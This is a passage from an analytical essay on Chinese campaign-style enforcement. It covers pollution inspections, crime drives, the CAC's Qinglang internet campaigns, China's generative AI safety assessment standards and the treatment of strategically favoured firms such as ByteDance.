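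This is the best evidence that repeated campaigns can have lasting effects, but it is narrower than it first appears. Shen and colleagues measured a gap between firms, which can close because powerful firms improve or because weaker ones get worse. They also had no uninspected comparison group, and Beijing was tightening its emission standards in the same years. The abstract of a later version, *Regularized campaigns as a new institution for effective governance*, claims a little more cautiously that the gaps "narrowed significantly".

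The two studies are compatible, because a plant can return to its old level of pollution without having more leeway than its neighbours. Karplus and Wu tracked pollution for up to 36 weeks after visits that might have been a one-off, and found that plants went back to cheaper practices. Shen and colleagues looked partly at a later period, when firms knew that the teams would come back, and found that locally important firms no longer had extra leeway to pollute.

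Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) studied compliance after "environmental talks" held between 2014 and 2016. They argued that the talks' effect lasts longer when the central government has real power over local enforcement as well as formal authority.

Zhou would expect repetition to have the opposite effect. In his account, a campaign works because it interrupts routine, so the more often the authorities run campaigns, the more routine they become and the less they achieve. Both views could be right, depending on how often campaigns run. An environmental team came to a province once every few years and had the power to end an official's career. The CAC almost always has a campaign running somewhere, and a platform's compliance staff deal with the next one as an ordinary part of the job.

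### Energy targets and crime

Campaigns can also work through the officials who run them. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015), in *Campaign-style enforcement and regulatory compliance*, studied the drive to save energy and cut emissions under the five-year plan for 2006 to 2010. They argued that a campaign can bring local practice back in line with official policy by mobilising resources and redistributing power. They concluded that campaigns can improve compliance when the centre offers incentives and makes it clear who answers to whom.

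A commentary in the same journal, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2015), objected that the study relied on implementing officials' reports about their own work, which they had an interest in presenting favorably. It also noted that results varied widely between provinces and that the theory does not sufficiently explain why. The objection about self-reporting also applies to much of the research on campaigns and to the CAC's tallies. Readings from smokestack monitors are harder to manipulate, though a firm may still switch a monitor off.

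Crime is harder to measure. In *Campaign-style law enforcement in China*, Wang and Wang (2025) used official documents, earlier research and interviews about local policing to study why the state keeps launching anti-crime campaigns. They attribute the campaigns to political elites who stir up moral panics and have long preferred heavy penalties, and to the failure of routine policing, partly because local officials collude with gangsters. They did not measure whether crime rebounded after a campaign. Their evidence is about the costs of campaigns, which include weaker rule of law, serious procedural injustice and a justice system that swings between harsh and mild periods.

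Those harms can be very serious. Courts passed an estimated 30,000 death sentences as a result of the 1983 "strike hard" drive, according to Yin and Mou. They also examined 368 court judgments from the later campaign against organised crime and describe how the authorities used quotas. In Shandong province, every basic-level prosecutor's office had to bring at least one gang case in 2018 or lose marks in its annual appraisal. An office in a county with no gangs would presumably have had to treat some other case as a gang case to avoid losing marks. By October 2019 the authorities had announced the elimination of 29,571 criminal gangs, but quotas like these make the count weak evidence that so many gangs existed.

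The crime campaigns also recur. Yin and Mou list national "strike hard" drives in 1983, 1996, 2001 and 2010, and the campaign against organised crime began in 2018. This repetition suggests that none of the earlier drives solved the problem permanently. But the leadership also had political reasons for starting them, so the repetition doesn't prove that crime had returned to its old level.

### Which explanation fits best?

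A shortage of money and staff explains less about pollution enforcement than one might expect. By the time of the inspections, the environment ministry was receiving readings directly from automatic monitors at about 30,000 major plants, which together produced over 75% of China's industrial emissions. It could have seen sulphur dioxide rising again after the teams left. But local bureaus decided which violations to punish, and many of them had reasons to punish few. Some places were short of money and staff, but more of either would not have removed those reasons.

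Zhou's explanation fits this better. In Shen and colleagues' data, the extra violations by important firms were concentrated in cities where a few firms dominated the economy, as one would expect if those firms had influence over the local bureau. Research on corruption also supports Zhou's explanation. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* used provincial data from 1998 to 2013 to test whether provinces enforced the rules more strictly when a larger share of their officials had been moved in from other posts. The share made little difference, but provinces responded strongly when the central leadership made corruption a priority.

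However, the central government also favours some companies. Karplus and Wu found that pollution came back fastest at power plants owned by higher levels of government, which outrank the city that is supposed to regulate the plants. Getting local officials to comply does little to restrain a company that more senior officials protect.

Legitimacy is the hardest explanation to test, because the same billboard can reassure the public and frighten an official. Zhou thinks that much of the fanfare is meant for officials, whose attention the leadership has to capture. Karplus and Wu suggest three possible motives for the inspections: the centre wanted to show effort and shift the blame for bad air onto local governments, a campaign was a more acceptable way of reaching past local authorities than permanent control, and public complaints gave Beijing useful information. The ministry could watch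 pollution return without stopping it, which fits the first motive well. But the leadership also put officials' careers at risk, which seems unnecessary if it only wanted to keep up appearances. According to Hillman, an official who failed to deliver during the organised-crime campaign could not be promoted, whatever else he had achieved.

So campaigns against pollution and crime seem to be mainly a way to force reluctant officials to act, with public display a strong second reason. The balance may be different online, where scarcity matters more because the volume of new content grows so fast and the CAC depends on companies to do most of the checking. The people whose habits it has to change are as likely to be platform managers who want traffic as local officials.

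### What a campaign can leave behind

Defenders of campaigns argue that a temporary drive can produce permanent improvements, such as a new rule, a budget line or a register of firms. The government often plans for this. For example, the last year of the organised-crime campaign was meant for building "long-lasting mechanisms" against crime.

Feng describes a good candidate in Hebei, a heavily polluted province next to Beijing. Local governments there used to order factories to stop work during severe smog, whether or not they met emissions standards. Li Ganjie, a former environment minister, complained in 2019 that some officials neglected pollution in normal times and then overreacted, even closing small restaurants and removing people's stoves. Hebei responded to such complaints with a "positive list" of firms that can keep operating during smog emergencies without production limits or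 inspections. To qualify, firms must meet emissions standards and other strict conditions. The province reviews the list every six months, and by late 2019 it covered 1,640 companies and projects.

For the firm in the invented example, complying in the eight routine months costs 8 million yuan and saves only 1.6 million in expected fines. If a place on a list like this is worth at least another 6.4 million a year, because the firm avoids shutdowns, it pays to comply all year. The province can thus use the threat of the next emergency to reward good behaviour between emergencies, at far lower cost than constant inspection. But Feng gives no emissions data for the firms on the list, so it is still unclear whether the list worked.

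The wider evidence on pollution is less favourable to campaigns. Sulphur dioxide did fall between 2015 and 2018, but Karplus and Wu credit tighter emission standards, which the government had proposed in 2014, and conclude that the inspections did not contribute to the long-run trend. The standards and the monitoring network, which dates from 2013, both existed before the first inspections, so in this case the campaign was a way to enforce permanent rules already in place. The inspections did establish a practice of inspecting, and the second round also covered two large companies owned by the central government, the kind of firm that a city can rarely control.

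### The missing study of Qinglang

No published study seems to have measured whether a Qinglang campaign changes what people post or what platforms allow after it ends. One reason is that a Qinglang campaign starts everywhere on the same day, so researchers can't compare places it has reached with places it hasn't. They could make that comparison for the environmental teams, which moved from province to province.

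Local drives offer a way around this. Beijing's AI drive of March 2026, for example, came before the national one. A researcher who had saved a daily sample of posts could compare platforms supervised by the Beijing office with those supervised by the Shanghai office, and see whether any difference lasted into April. The sample would have to include posts that the platforms later deleted, because counting only the posts still online would make every campaign look like a success.

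Until someone does this, the pollution studies are the best guide, and they suggest that whether a campaign's effects last depends on how easily people can undo what they did to comply. A seller who takes down a fake doctor's video in May can easily upload another in September, so that kind of offence will probably return. Filing is more like buying equipment, because a company that has gone through the security assessment and registered its AI service gains little by withdrawing. A campaign that pushes unfiled services to register could therefore have a lasting effect. Monthly figures for new filings before and after each AI campaign would show whether that has happened.

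Labelling is somewhere in between, because a platform builds the system once but must keep applying it. The CAC's action against CapCut over missing labels fell outside any national AI campaign by only two days, so it is weak evidence of steady enforcement between campaigns.

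## Which harms does internet enforcement pursue first?

The rules on generative AI give fairly good support to the view that China polices content, and politically sensitive content above all, before other harms. Targets that ordinary users can see on their screens, such as fake doctors, unlabelled videos and invented delivery riders, can also give this impression. China Media Project takes roughly this view, describing fear as the basic tool with which the CAC and the propaganda department enforce political controls. The campaigns support it less, because they also target fraud, sexual exploitation of children and misuse of personal data.

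### Which AI services the rules cover

China's rules on generative AI are strictest for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (舆论属性或社会动员能力), meaning services that could shape what many people think or bring them together to act. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), the main regulation, the Interim Measures of 2023, requires these services to undergo a security assessment and adhere to "core socialist values", the Party's official list of virtues such as patriotism and harmony.

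This test doesn't depend on a model's capability, so it covers a simple chatbot that millions of people use but not a far more powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ until a second order revoked it in 2025. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a threshold based on it covers the largest models, whoever uses them.

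Levy and Perl conclude that China classifies AI systems mainly by their capacity to shape political discourse, and much less by the harm they could do to individual rights. This is right about which services must undergo the assessment but less accurate about what the assessment covers, since seven of its risk categories concern individual rights.

### The 31 risks

Companies that file a service have followed the tests in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on that document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. Both list the same 31 risks in five groups. The table also shows the minimum number of keywords and test questions for each group. For example, a group of eight risks needs at least 400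 questions, because each risk needs at least 50.

| Group | Risks | Minimum keywords | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | none | 100 |
| Individual rights | 7 | none | 140 |
| Reliability | 2 | none | 40 |

Only eight of the 31 risks on this list fall under core socialist values, and three of those are plainly political: inciting subversion, inciting separatism, and endangering national security or the national image. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information, which many democracies also restrict in some form.

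The tests give the political group more weight than this count implies. Companies use keyword lists to filter training data and check what a model produces. A list needs at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates, but it only has to cover the first two groups. Each risk under core socialist values needs at least 200 keywords, each type of discrimination needs at least 100, and the other 14 risks need none.

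The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. A tester, who may also work for the company, asks the model at least 1,000 of them. The model passes if at least 90% of its answers contain none of the risks.

In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought not to answer. The bank of these questions again has to cover only the first two groups. The model must also answer at least 95% of a sample of ordinary questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and on gender and health. A company therefore can't pass by having its model avoid Chinese politics altogether.

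The 90% pass rate is an average across all the risks, and every bad answer counts the same. Suppose a question bank has exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 140 on commercial wrongs and reliability. A model could get all 140 wrong and still pass, because they make up only 7% of the bank. A model could also pass this part of the assessment while failing every question on a political risk with 50 questions. An average is a reasonable measure of how often a chatbot insults people or repeats rumours, but it would be a poor test for instructions on making a nerve agent, because a single correct answer could be enough to cause a disaster.

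None of the 31 risks mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester could put a recipe for a pathogen under harm to national security or to people's health, but the list doesn't require testers to ask about one. The general provisions of the 2024 document did tell companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But this warning was in chapter 4 and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could meet every requirement without testing for any of these dangers.

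The 2025 standard omits the warning, but it adds a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. It also keeps a rule that services for critical infrastructure or automatic control need protection in proportion to the risk. Both duties concern technical safety, but neither comes with a pass rate, and companies have much more freedom in how they meet them.

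### The same risks in Europe and America

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorted the risks in eight government policies and 16 company policies into 314 detailed types under 45 broader categories. Five Chinese documents, including TC260's, covered 23 of the 45 categories, the same number as the EU's rules. The paper gives two different counts for the American order of 2023, 16 and 20.

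All three governments' rules covered privacy, discrimination, unfair market practices, automated decisions and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. (The paper gives the number of shared categories as seven but lists ten.) Only the Chinese government's rules included "disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests. One of the Chinese documents, on ethics reviews, provides for extra scrutiny of systems that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous systems that could endanger people's safety or health. Chinese regulators therefore seem to have added political harms to an otherwise fairly familiar list of concerns.

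The paper also compared the 2023 Interim Measures with the user policies of two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Baidu. The policies included nearly all of the regulation's risk categories, but neither company mentioned the unsafe operation of autonomous systems or advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine. These two categories are among the closest to physical safety, though the companies did make users bear the risks of relying on the service.

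This evidence is a limited guide to priorities because the paper recorded whether a document mentions a risk, not how strictly anyone enforces rules about it. The paper also left out the policies some developers use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, for example because it could help with biological or cyber attacks. It therefore provides little evidence of how China compares on catastrophic risk.

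### What the campaigns target

The targets of Qinglang campaigns are better evidence of priorities in practice. The table's third column lists content that the authorities object to for its message, mood or taste, and the fourth lists conduct that can harm particular people or businesses. Some entries could go in either column.

| Start | Drive | Message, mood or taste | Harm to people or businesses |
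|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Spring Festival | viral dramas, year-end commentary | misleading travel content |
| Mar 2024 | Businesses | – | false claims about companies, extortion |
| Aug 2024 | Livestreams | "soft pornography" | fake charity, fake experts |
| Apr 2025 | AI misuse | fake news, pornography | impersonation, cloned voices |
| Jul 2025 | Self-media | posts that cite no source | uncertified creators |
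| Sep 2025 | "Negative emotions" | pessimism, group antagonism, conspiracy theories | – |
| Feb 2026 | Spring Festival | wealth display, "marriage fears", AI junk | impersonation, online gambling |
| Jun 2026 | Account names | prohibited information in names | impersonation, illegal trades |
| Jul 2026 | Minors | "bad values", violent animations | sexual approaches, fraud, exposure of private details |

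The entries for 2024 and for the second half of 2025 come from China Media Project's timeline, which covers only some drives. Of the drives listed, only the one on negative emotions has nothing in the last column.

That drive is also the clearest case of policing opinion. Its targets included excessive self-deprecation. China Media Project asks how anyone would tell ordinary negativity from the "malicious incitement" the CAC had banned. A platform that can't tell them apart will probably delete both.

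The holiday drives are nearly as broad. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Spring Festival drive of February 2026 covered content that encourages "marriage fears" or "childbearing anxiety", and people who flaunt their wealth under the guise of holiday shopping. etnet adds posts that promote staying single or childless, presumably a target because the government wants more births. The drive also targeted invented family quarrels, such as rows between wives and their mothers-in-law, which accounts churn out to attract traffic. But the same notice covered gambling disguised as holiday games, and rumours about transport and public emergencies, which could do real damage during the busiest travel season.

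The CAC's published priorities for 2025 were similarly mixed. According to China Daily (2025), AI misuse came first, and the CAC was concerned about misinformation and the use of water armies to manipulate public opinion. The other goals were to address misinformation from influencers, malicious marketing in short videos and rumours that damage businesses, and to protect minors. None of these goals openly targets dissent, although officials could use a vague offence like misinformation against it.

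The drive on account names shows how a consumer-protection campaign could also serve political ends. It began on 18 June 2026, ran for three months, and targeted problems such as impersonation and disguised identities. The International Campaign for Tibet, which campaigns for Tibetan rights, accepts in *China launches three-month crackdown on the internet* (2026) that such drives address real problems like fraud, but expects platforms to respond by further restricting accounts that post in Tibetan. It made this prediction two weeks into the drive and cited no cases arising from it. The group has stronger evidence about existing restrictions. Images of the Dalai Lama have long led to suspended accounts and sometimes arrests, and WeChat filters religious terms such as Kalachakra, a Buddhist teaching and ritual.

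Those restrictions apply all year, whatever the current campaign is about, so lists of campaign targets probably understate how much political control matters to the authorities. Campaigns add effort where routine enforcement falls short, and a subject that platforms already suppress every day may never need one.

### Children, personal data and fraud

The campaign to protect minors is the best evidence that the CAC also cares about other harms. The CAC's July notice lists 17 problems for the first phase, which covered the summer holidays. At least six involve sexual approaches or sexual material, such as pretending to look for a best friend to get private photos from children, or recruiting children as "underwear testers" to get sexualised pictures. Other targets were message boards that expose children's personal details and offer paid abuse, vendors who sell e-cigarettes under code words,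 and sellers who teach children to get past face-recognition checks. The notice describes only one of the 17, staged videos about truancy and "lying flat" (giving up on ambition), as spreading bad values.

The second phase dealt more with how products work. Platforms may not design recommendation algorithms that encourage addiction or overspending, or use features such as "people nearby" to lead minors into harmful friendships. The CAC also told local offices to look at third-party smartwatch apps that push children to spend money. This phase also covered recommended content with "bad values", but the rules on algorithms show that the CAC sometimes regulates a system's design as well as the posts on it.

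Privacy is another regular target. In April 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the police announced joint campaigns covering apps, SDKs (the ready-made components that developers build into apps), online advertising, education, transport, healthcare and finance, according to Lexis China's *Three Authorities Launch 2026 Series of Special Campaigns on Personal Information Protection* (2026). Enforcement also happens outside national campaigns. *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that several national and provincial bodies had recently named or delisted apps that infringed users' rights, and that a Guangzhou court had published a criminal case about people who worked out the personal details behind encrypted data and sold them.

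The CAC also protects businesses. *Websites urged to help combat online infringement* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the CAC began a two-month drive against people who defame companies, extort money from them or file malicious complaints. The drive helps honest firms, but it also gives companies a way to get rid of unwelcome criticism, so it is only partly evidence of concern for ordinary victims.

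Other agencies handle much of the rest of internet enforcement, so judging China's priorities from the CAC alone would also be misleading. The police deal with fraud and hacking, and the market regulator deals with false advertising. The 2026 AI campaign, which the CAC coordinated with the police, covered AI-enabled fraud and intellectual property violations as well as disinformation, according to The Next Web. In the police's 2026 internet campaign, rumours accounted for a little under a third of the cases by mid-September.

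Most targets are posts, pictures, accounts or sales pitches, so in that sense content comes first. It is harder to argue that the campaigns put political content first, since so many of them concern scams or children. The political emphasis is clearest in the standing rules, particularly in which AI services need an assessment and in the keyword and refusal tests.

### Why content leads

The simplest explanation is the mandate of the CAC, a Party office with roots in the propaganda system. According to the *People's Daily* summary, Xi told the November 2025 Politburo session that positive voices and mainstream values should shape the internet and make it an important place for guiding people's thinking and morals. In their introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), CSET's translators note that the Party still worries about controlling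 online discourse, and that Xi seems to see AI more as an aid to that control than a threat to it. An agency with these instructions has good reason to ask first what a new chatbot might tell the public about the Party.

But Xi also said that online disorder harms people's interests, and called on the authorities to cut off the profits behind it. So the mandate covers scams as well as politics, and it doesn't fully explain why the CAC focuses so much more on visible content than on dangers inside a model.

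Visibility probably explains much of that difference. Anyone with a phone can report a pornographic video or a rumour. In January 2026 the authorities and platforms received 22.146 million public reports of illegal or harmful content, 30.9% more than a year earlier, according to GMT8 Press' *In January of this year, a total of 22.146 million cases* (2026). The CAC's own centre received 418,000 of these, local offices received 676,000, and platforms received the remaining 95% or so. Each report identifies something a moderator can inspect, delete and count. Users don't report that a model has become good at designing viruses, because using it for homework or recipes wouldn't reveal that ability.

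Companies can also police visible content with tools they already have. A keyword filter can catch a slogan within seconds of someone adding it to the list. But a company needs specialists, a realistic test and a lot of time to find out whether a model could help an attacker break into a power grid, and the answer may still be uncertain.

Officials' careers are a plausible third reason, though there is less evidence for it. Xi told officials at every level to strengthen their "political responsibility" (政治责任) for managing the internet and to solve prominent problems promptly. An official given that instruction will worry most about problems his superiors can see. He may have to explain a false story about a dam collapse in his city the same evening it spreads, but if a local company trains a dangerous model, nothing may happen for years, and by then he will probably have another job. This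 explanation would fit Green and colleagues' finding that local officials delete too much to keep their districts calm and get promoted. But it remains an inference, and testing it would require appraisal records that show which failures kept officials from being promoted.

The authorities also pursue privacy violations that users can't see, so visibility and careers can't be the whole explanation. When an app secretly copies a user's contact list, nothing appears on the screen to report, and someone has to examine the software to detect the copying. China has had a personal information law since 2021, and technical bodies such as the national computer virus centre help the authorities find offenders. A hidden harm can evidently become a routine target once a law defines the offence and someone in government knows how to test for it.

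## Do strategically favoured firms get lighter enforcement?

Strategically favoured firms probably do get lighter enforcement in some respects. The government softened its rules on generative AI before they took effect, and the CAC's published AI cases mostly concern small accounts and apps. But in April 2026 the CAC named and warned three products belonging to ByteDance, one of China's leading AI developers, and from late 2020 regulators treated several of the country's most successful companies very harshly.

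Regulators can go easy on a company in three main ways. They can write softer rules, for example by dropping a deadline that developers say they can't meet. They can bring fewer cases against the company, or bring them later than they would against other companies. Or they can choose a lighter penalty, or keep the penalty private so that competitors and journalists don't hear of it.

It matters which of these is happening. A softer rule helps every company it covers, including small ones, so it is evidence that the state favours the industry, but not much evidence that it favours the leading firms. Dropping a case helps a single company. A private penalty may be as severe as a public one, so it can look lenient from outside when it isn't.

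### Why regulators do too little, then too much

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang gives the fullest account of how Chinese regulators treat large technology companies. (She is not the Zhang who co-wrote the study of repeated environmental inspections.) *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix, 2024) describes the framework of Zhang's book *High Wire* as a "dynamic pyramid model" of the main players and their incentives.

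In an interview with The Wire China, Zhang explained the model through officials' career incentives. Officials answer to their superiors, so they pay close attention to what the leadership wants. In the 2010s the leadership wanted internet companies to grow, so agencies avoided strict action even when competitors complained, as the retailer JD.com did about Alibaba. When the leadership signalled a crackdown in late 2020, the agencies had reasons to go too far. They needed to show loyalty, and an agency that held back could lose jurisdiction to others that were expanding their powers. The agencies faced few checks, and the companies rarely resisted.

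This is close to Zhou's account of campaigns, in which officials are cautious until their superiors' wishes are clear and then overdo it. Zhang adds that companies help shape those wishes. Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, first proposed the "Internet Plus" policy that the government adopted in 2015, and he has submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature. Some companies have state funds or relatives of senior leaders among their investors. Many rely on academics who advise the regulators, and some hire former officials.

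Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to AI. The government regulates AI companies, but it also invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict. In 2023 it was also worried about a weak economy and American restrictions on chips. Harms such as discrimination and job losses had not yet threatened political stability. She expected the authorities to stay strict only about controlling public discussion. She told The Wire China that people who make deepfakes might be prosecuted, but that large companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and MiniMax would be protected.

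A critic could reply that China requires more of AI companies before a launch than other countries do. Zhang herself called it the only country to require a licence for generative AI services that can shape public opinion. Her evidence of lenient enforcement also covered a short period. When she wrote in spring 2024 that no AI company had yet been held accountable for an infringement under the new AI laws, the generative AI rules had been in force for only about eight months. The French privacy regulator took about as long to issue the first large fine under Europe's data protection law, which few people would call lax.

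This reply is a good answer to the claim that Chinese AI regulation is weak in general, but it is less effective against Zhang's narrower claim, because filing mainly tests for forbidden content, and the authorities could be strict about that while ignoring copyright or discrimination. Licensing also became easier. Eleven companies had approval within two weeks of the rules taking effect, and lawyers told Zhang that by late 2023 many companies only had to register their security assessments with a local CAC office.

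### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The internet companies had also been strategically favoured before regulators moved against them. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators published draft rules requiring online lenders to provide at least 30% of the money for loans they funded jointly with a bank. The next day, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. About a week later, the market regulator published draft competition guidelines for online platforms. Agencies responsible for banking, data security, education and other fields soon took action too.

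The main fines came over the next three years.

| Company | Date | Who imposed it | Fine | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | April 2021 | Market regulator | 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) | Making merchants sell only on its platform |
| DiDi | July 2022 | CAC | 8.0 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) | Data security and personal information |
| Ant Group | July 2023 | Financial regulators | 7.1 billion yuan ($1.0 billion) | Governance, consumer protection and payments |

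The fines add up to about $5 billion. Zhang cites an estimate that the crackdown reduced the market value of China's large technology companies by more than $1 trillion. Some of that fall probably had other causes, such as the pandemic and trouble in the property market, but even a tenth of the fall would be twenty times the fines. A list of fines therefore greatly understates how much a hostile regulator can cost a company.

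The central bank had practical reasons to worry about Ant, and Zhang rejects the common view that the Party simply wanted more control over private business. Private financial groups with concentrated ownership and opaque structures had recently run into scandal, and the central bank feared having to rescue the next one. Ant passed most of the risk of its lending to state-owned banks. Before its planned listing, investors valued it at $320 billion, more than JPMorgan. Regulators had been preparing stricter rules since 2018, but they had not stopped Ant from growing that large before the leadership gave its signal.

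Official favour then partly returned. Ma had given up control of Ant, and DiDi had announced its withdrawal from the New York stock market. But Zhang says the competitive landscape hardly changed, with Alibaba and DiDi losing only a little market share. Officials presented the Ant fine as part of the end of the clean-up. In February 2025, Ma and Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, attended a meeting Xi held with private entrepreneurs.

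The crackdown is strong evidence that success and earlier official support don't protect a company permanently. It is less useful for predicting when the leadership would act against an AI developer. The authorities let Ant's lending business expand for years, and they now know that a sudden crackdown can hurt investment. In December 2023, a draft rule on video games, which the regulator had apparently seen as routine, caused a sharp fall in the market. Zhang concluded that agencies had become more afraid to act. The same fear could delay action against an AI company, even if officials thought it was justified.

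### How the 2023 AI rules became softer

The best evidence of softer rules is the difference between the draft and final versions of the CAC's generative AI regulation. The CAC published the draft in April 2023. In July it issued the final text, the Interim Measures, with six other government bodies. Three of them, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the state planning agency, are responsible for promoting AI. The table is based on Zhang's comparison of the two versions.

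| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take appropriate measures |
| Training data | Must meet strict standards of truth, accuracy and objectivity | Provider must take appropriate measures |
| Model that produces illegal content | Provider must fine-tune it within three months | No three-month deadline |
| User who breaks the rules | Provider must suspend or end the service | Provider may give a warning or limit functions |
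| User conduct covered | Includes breaches of commercial and social ethics | Illegal acts only |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No specific ban |

The final text also explicitly covers only services offered to the public, and it adds the law promoting scientific and technological progress as one of its legal bases. Zhang reads the changes as a victory over the CAC for the ministries that wanted growth, and as a signal to investors and to the officials who would later enforce the rules.

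Some of the changes helped the industry, but a regulator with no wish to favour it might have made them too. A language model produces text that is likely to follow from what came before, and no developer in 2023 could guarantee that all of it was true. The government would have had to drop the requirement that output be true or ignore constant violations. A three-month deadline might also have been unrealistic for a company that needed to change and retest a large model.

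Dropping the ban on profiling is harder to explain this way. A company can run a chatbot without profiling its users, so the change seems to have been a real concession to industry at users' expense, although China's personal information law still applied. The final text kept the duty to uphold core socialist values. So the industry won changes on accuracy, deadlines and privacy, but not on political content, which fits Zhang's argument quite well.

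Chinese lawmakers have softened drafts for other industries as well. They dropped most of the eight detailed data-protection provisions in the first draft of the E-Commerce Law after lobbying by technology companies. The 2023 changes also helped small AI companies, perhaps more than large ones, because small companies have fewer lawyers to deal with a strict regulation. The changes are therefore good evidence that the state favours AI development, but weak evidence that it favours particular developers.

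Some of the later rules have also been strict. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for AI that imitates a human personality. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, services would have to remind users after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to AI, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and get separate consent before training a model on a user's conversations. These rules affect products from the largest developers. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents ahead of the new rules.

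### Who gets praised and who gets punished

The 2026 AI campaign provides some evidence about cases and penalties. When the CAC reported on the first phase in July, it mentioned the largest companies mainly for their improvements. According to Global Times, Huawei had added checks to its app store, Alibaba had improved its system for matching digital fingerprints and blocking keywords, Zhipu had built a model to review several kinds of media, and DeepSeek had added anomaly detection to its data collection to prevent tampering. The article did not name any of the 14,000 AI products that the authorities dealt with in the same period.

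The CAC's September report follows the same pattern. It credits Douyin, Tencent, Baidu and other platforms with better detection of illegal content. It also credits four leading chatbots (ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qianwen and Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan) with checking training material strictly and limiting forbidden output. The report partly masks the offenders' names.

However, the cases involve the large platforms. Six of the seven typical cases concern accounts, and each of the six includes at least one account on Douyin and one on WeChat. Kuaishou appears in five. Under the "primary responsibility" rule, the CAC could have punished the platforms for failing to manage these accounts, but the report mentions no such penalty and praises Douyin and Kuaishou by name.

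This may be forbearance, but there is also an innocent explanation. Douyin and WeChat have so many users that they would appear in most random samples of Chinese accounts even if they moderated better than any other platform. And the CAC can punish a platform only if it failed in its duty, and a few bad accounts don't prove that it did. To judge the platforms, we would need to know how much forbidden material each one carried per million posts and how quickly it removed that material.

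Other campaigns on AI and video have also focused on accounts. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reported in February that the authorities had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. Regulators ordered the platforms to step up inspections, but penalised the accounts. In November 2025, according to Bird & Bird, the CAC acted against more than 11,000 accounts that impersonated public figures, many of them to sell goods by livestream. It told the platforms to clean up and to publish notices about the cleanup.

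Small companies can also avoid publicity. In July 2026 The Beijing News reported on a drive against staged short videos that lacked the required labels. The CAC published the full names of 18 accounts and said they had been closed or banned from posting. It also told local offices to call in some "small and medium platforms" (中小平台) that had not applied the labelling rules strictly, but it did not name them. So a missing name does not by itself show that a company is large or favoured, and Chinese regulators seem more willing to name users than companies of any size.

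That report does contain one hint of unequal treatment, since only small and medium platforms were called in. The major platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times. Those numbers suggest the major platforms had done a lot of work, but also that a lot of unlabelled video had reached their users.

### The action against ByteDance

On 28 April 2026, the CAC took action over missing AI labels in Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), Cat Box and Jimeng, all products of ByteDance, which also owns Douyin. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that strategically favoured firms are simply immune from enforcement.

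The CAC made the announcement on its official WeChat account. HK01 reported that, besides the talks, correction orders and warnings, the local office had dealt strictly with the people responsible. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) described this as "strict penalties on responsible personnel". Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. None of the three reports mentions a fine or a suspension of the products.

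Jianying is too large to be a token target. HK01 reported that it had more than 800 million monthly users worldwide by the end of 2024. The CAC acted just over five weeks after warning platforms that it would collect evidence of labelling failures, punish them and publicly expose the offenders. It carried out that threat against ByteDance, one of the best-known companies in China, two years after Zhang had named the company among those that regulators would protect.

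However, she predicted only that regulators were highly unlikely to take "very aggressive action" against large AI firms, and a warning is mild compared with the treatment of DiDi. The CAC ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app soon after opening its review of the company.

An earlier action under the same labelling rules offers a better comparison. On 25 November 2025, according to Bird & Bird, the CAC announced action against a batch of apps with missing or misplaced labels. It summoned the operators and set deadlines for corrections, and the measures also included removing apps from stores and taking them offline. The ByteDance case was therefore not the first punishment under the rules, though it may have been the first in which the authorities publicly named companies. The financial news outlet Yicai, as United Daily News reported, had called it the first time they did both.

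The CAC acted against the November apps less than three months after the rules took effect and removed at least some of them. ByteDance's products faced public action after nearly eight months and apparently stayed available. Both the timing and the severity are what one would expect if regulators favoured a leading AI company.

This is still only one comparison, and the cases may have differed in important ways. The apps that disappeared in November may have ignored the deadline or left out every label, while ByteDance may have made narrower mistakes and fixed them quickly. The CAC might also think it unreasonable to take a video editor away from hundreds of millions of people over a missing label. And ByteDance's customers and competitors learned which of its products had broken the law, a harm that the apps in Bird & Bird's summary apparently avoided.

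### Campaigns that protect companies

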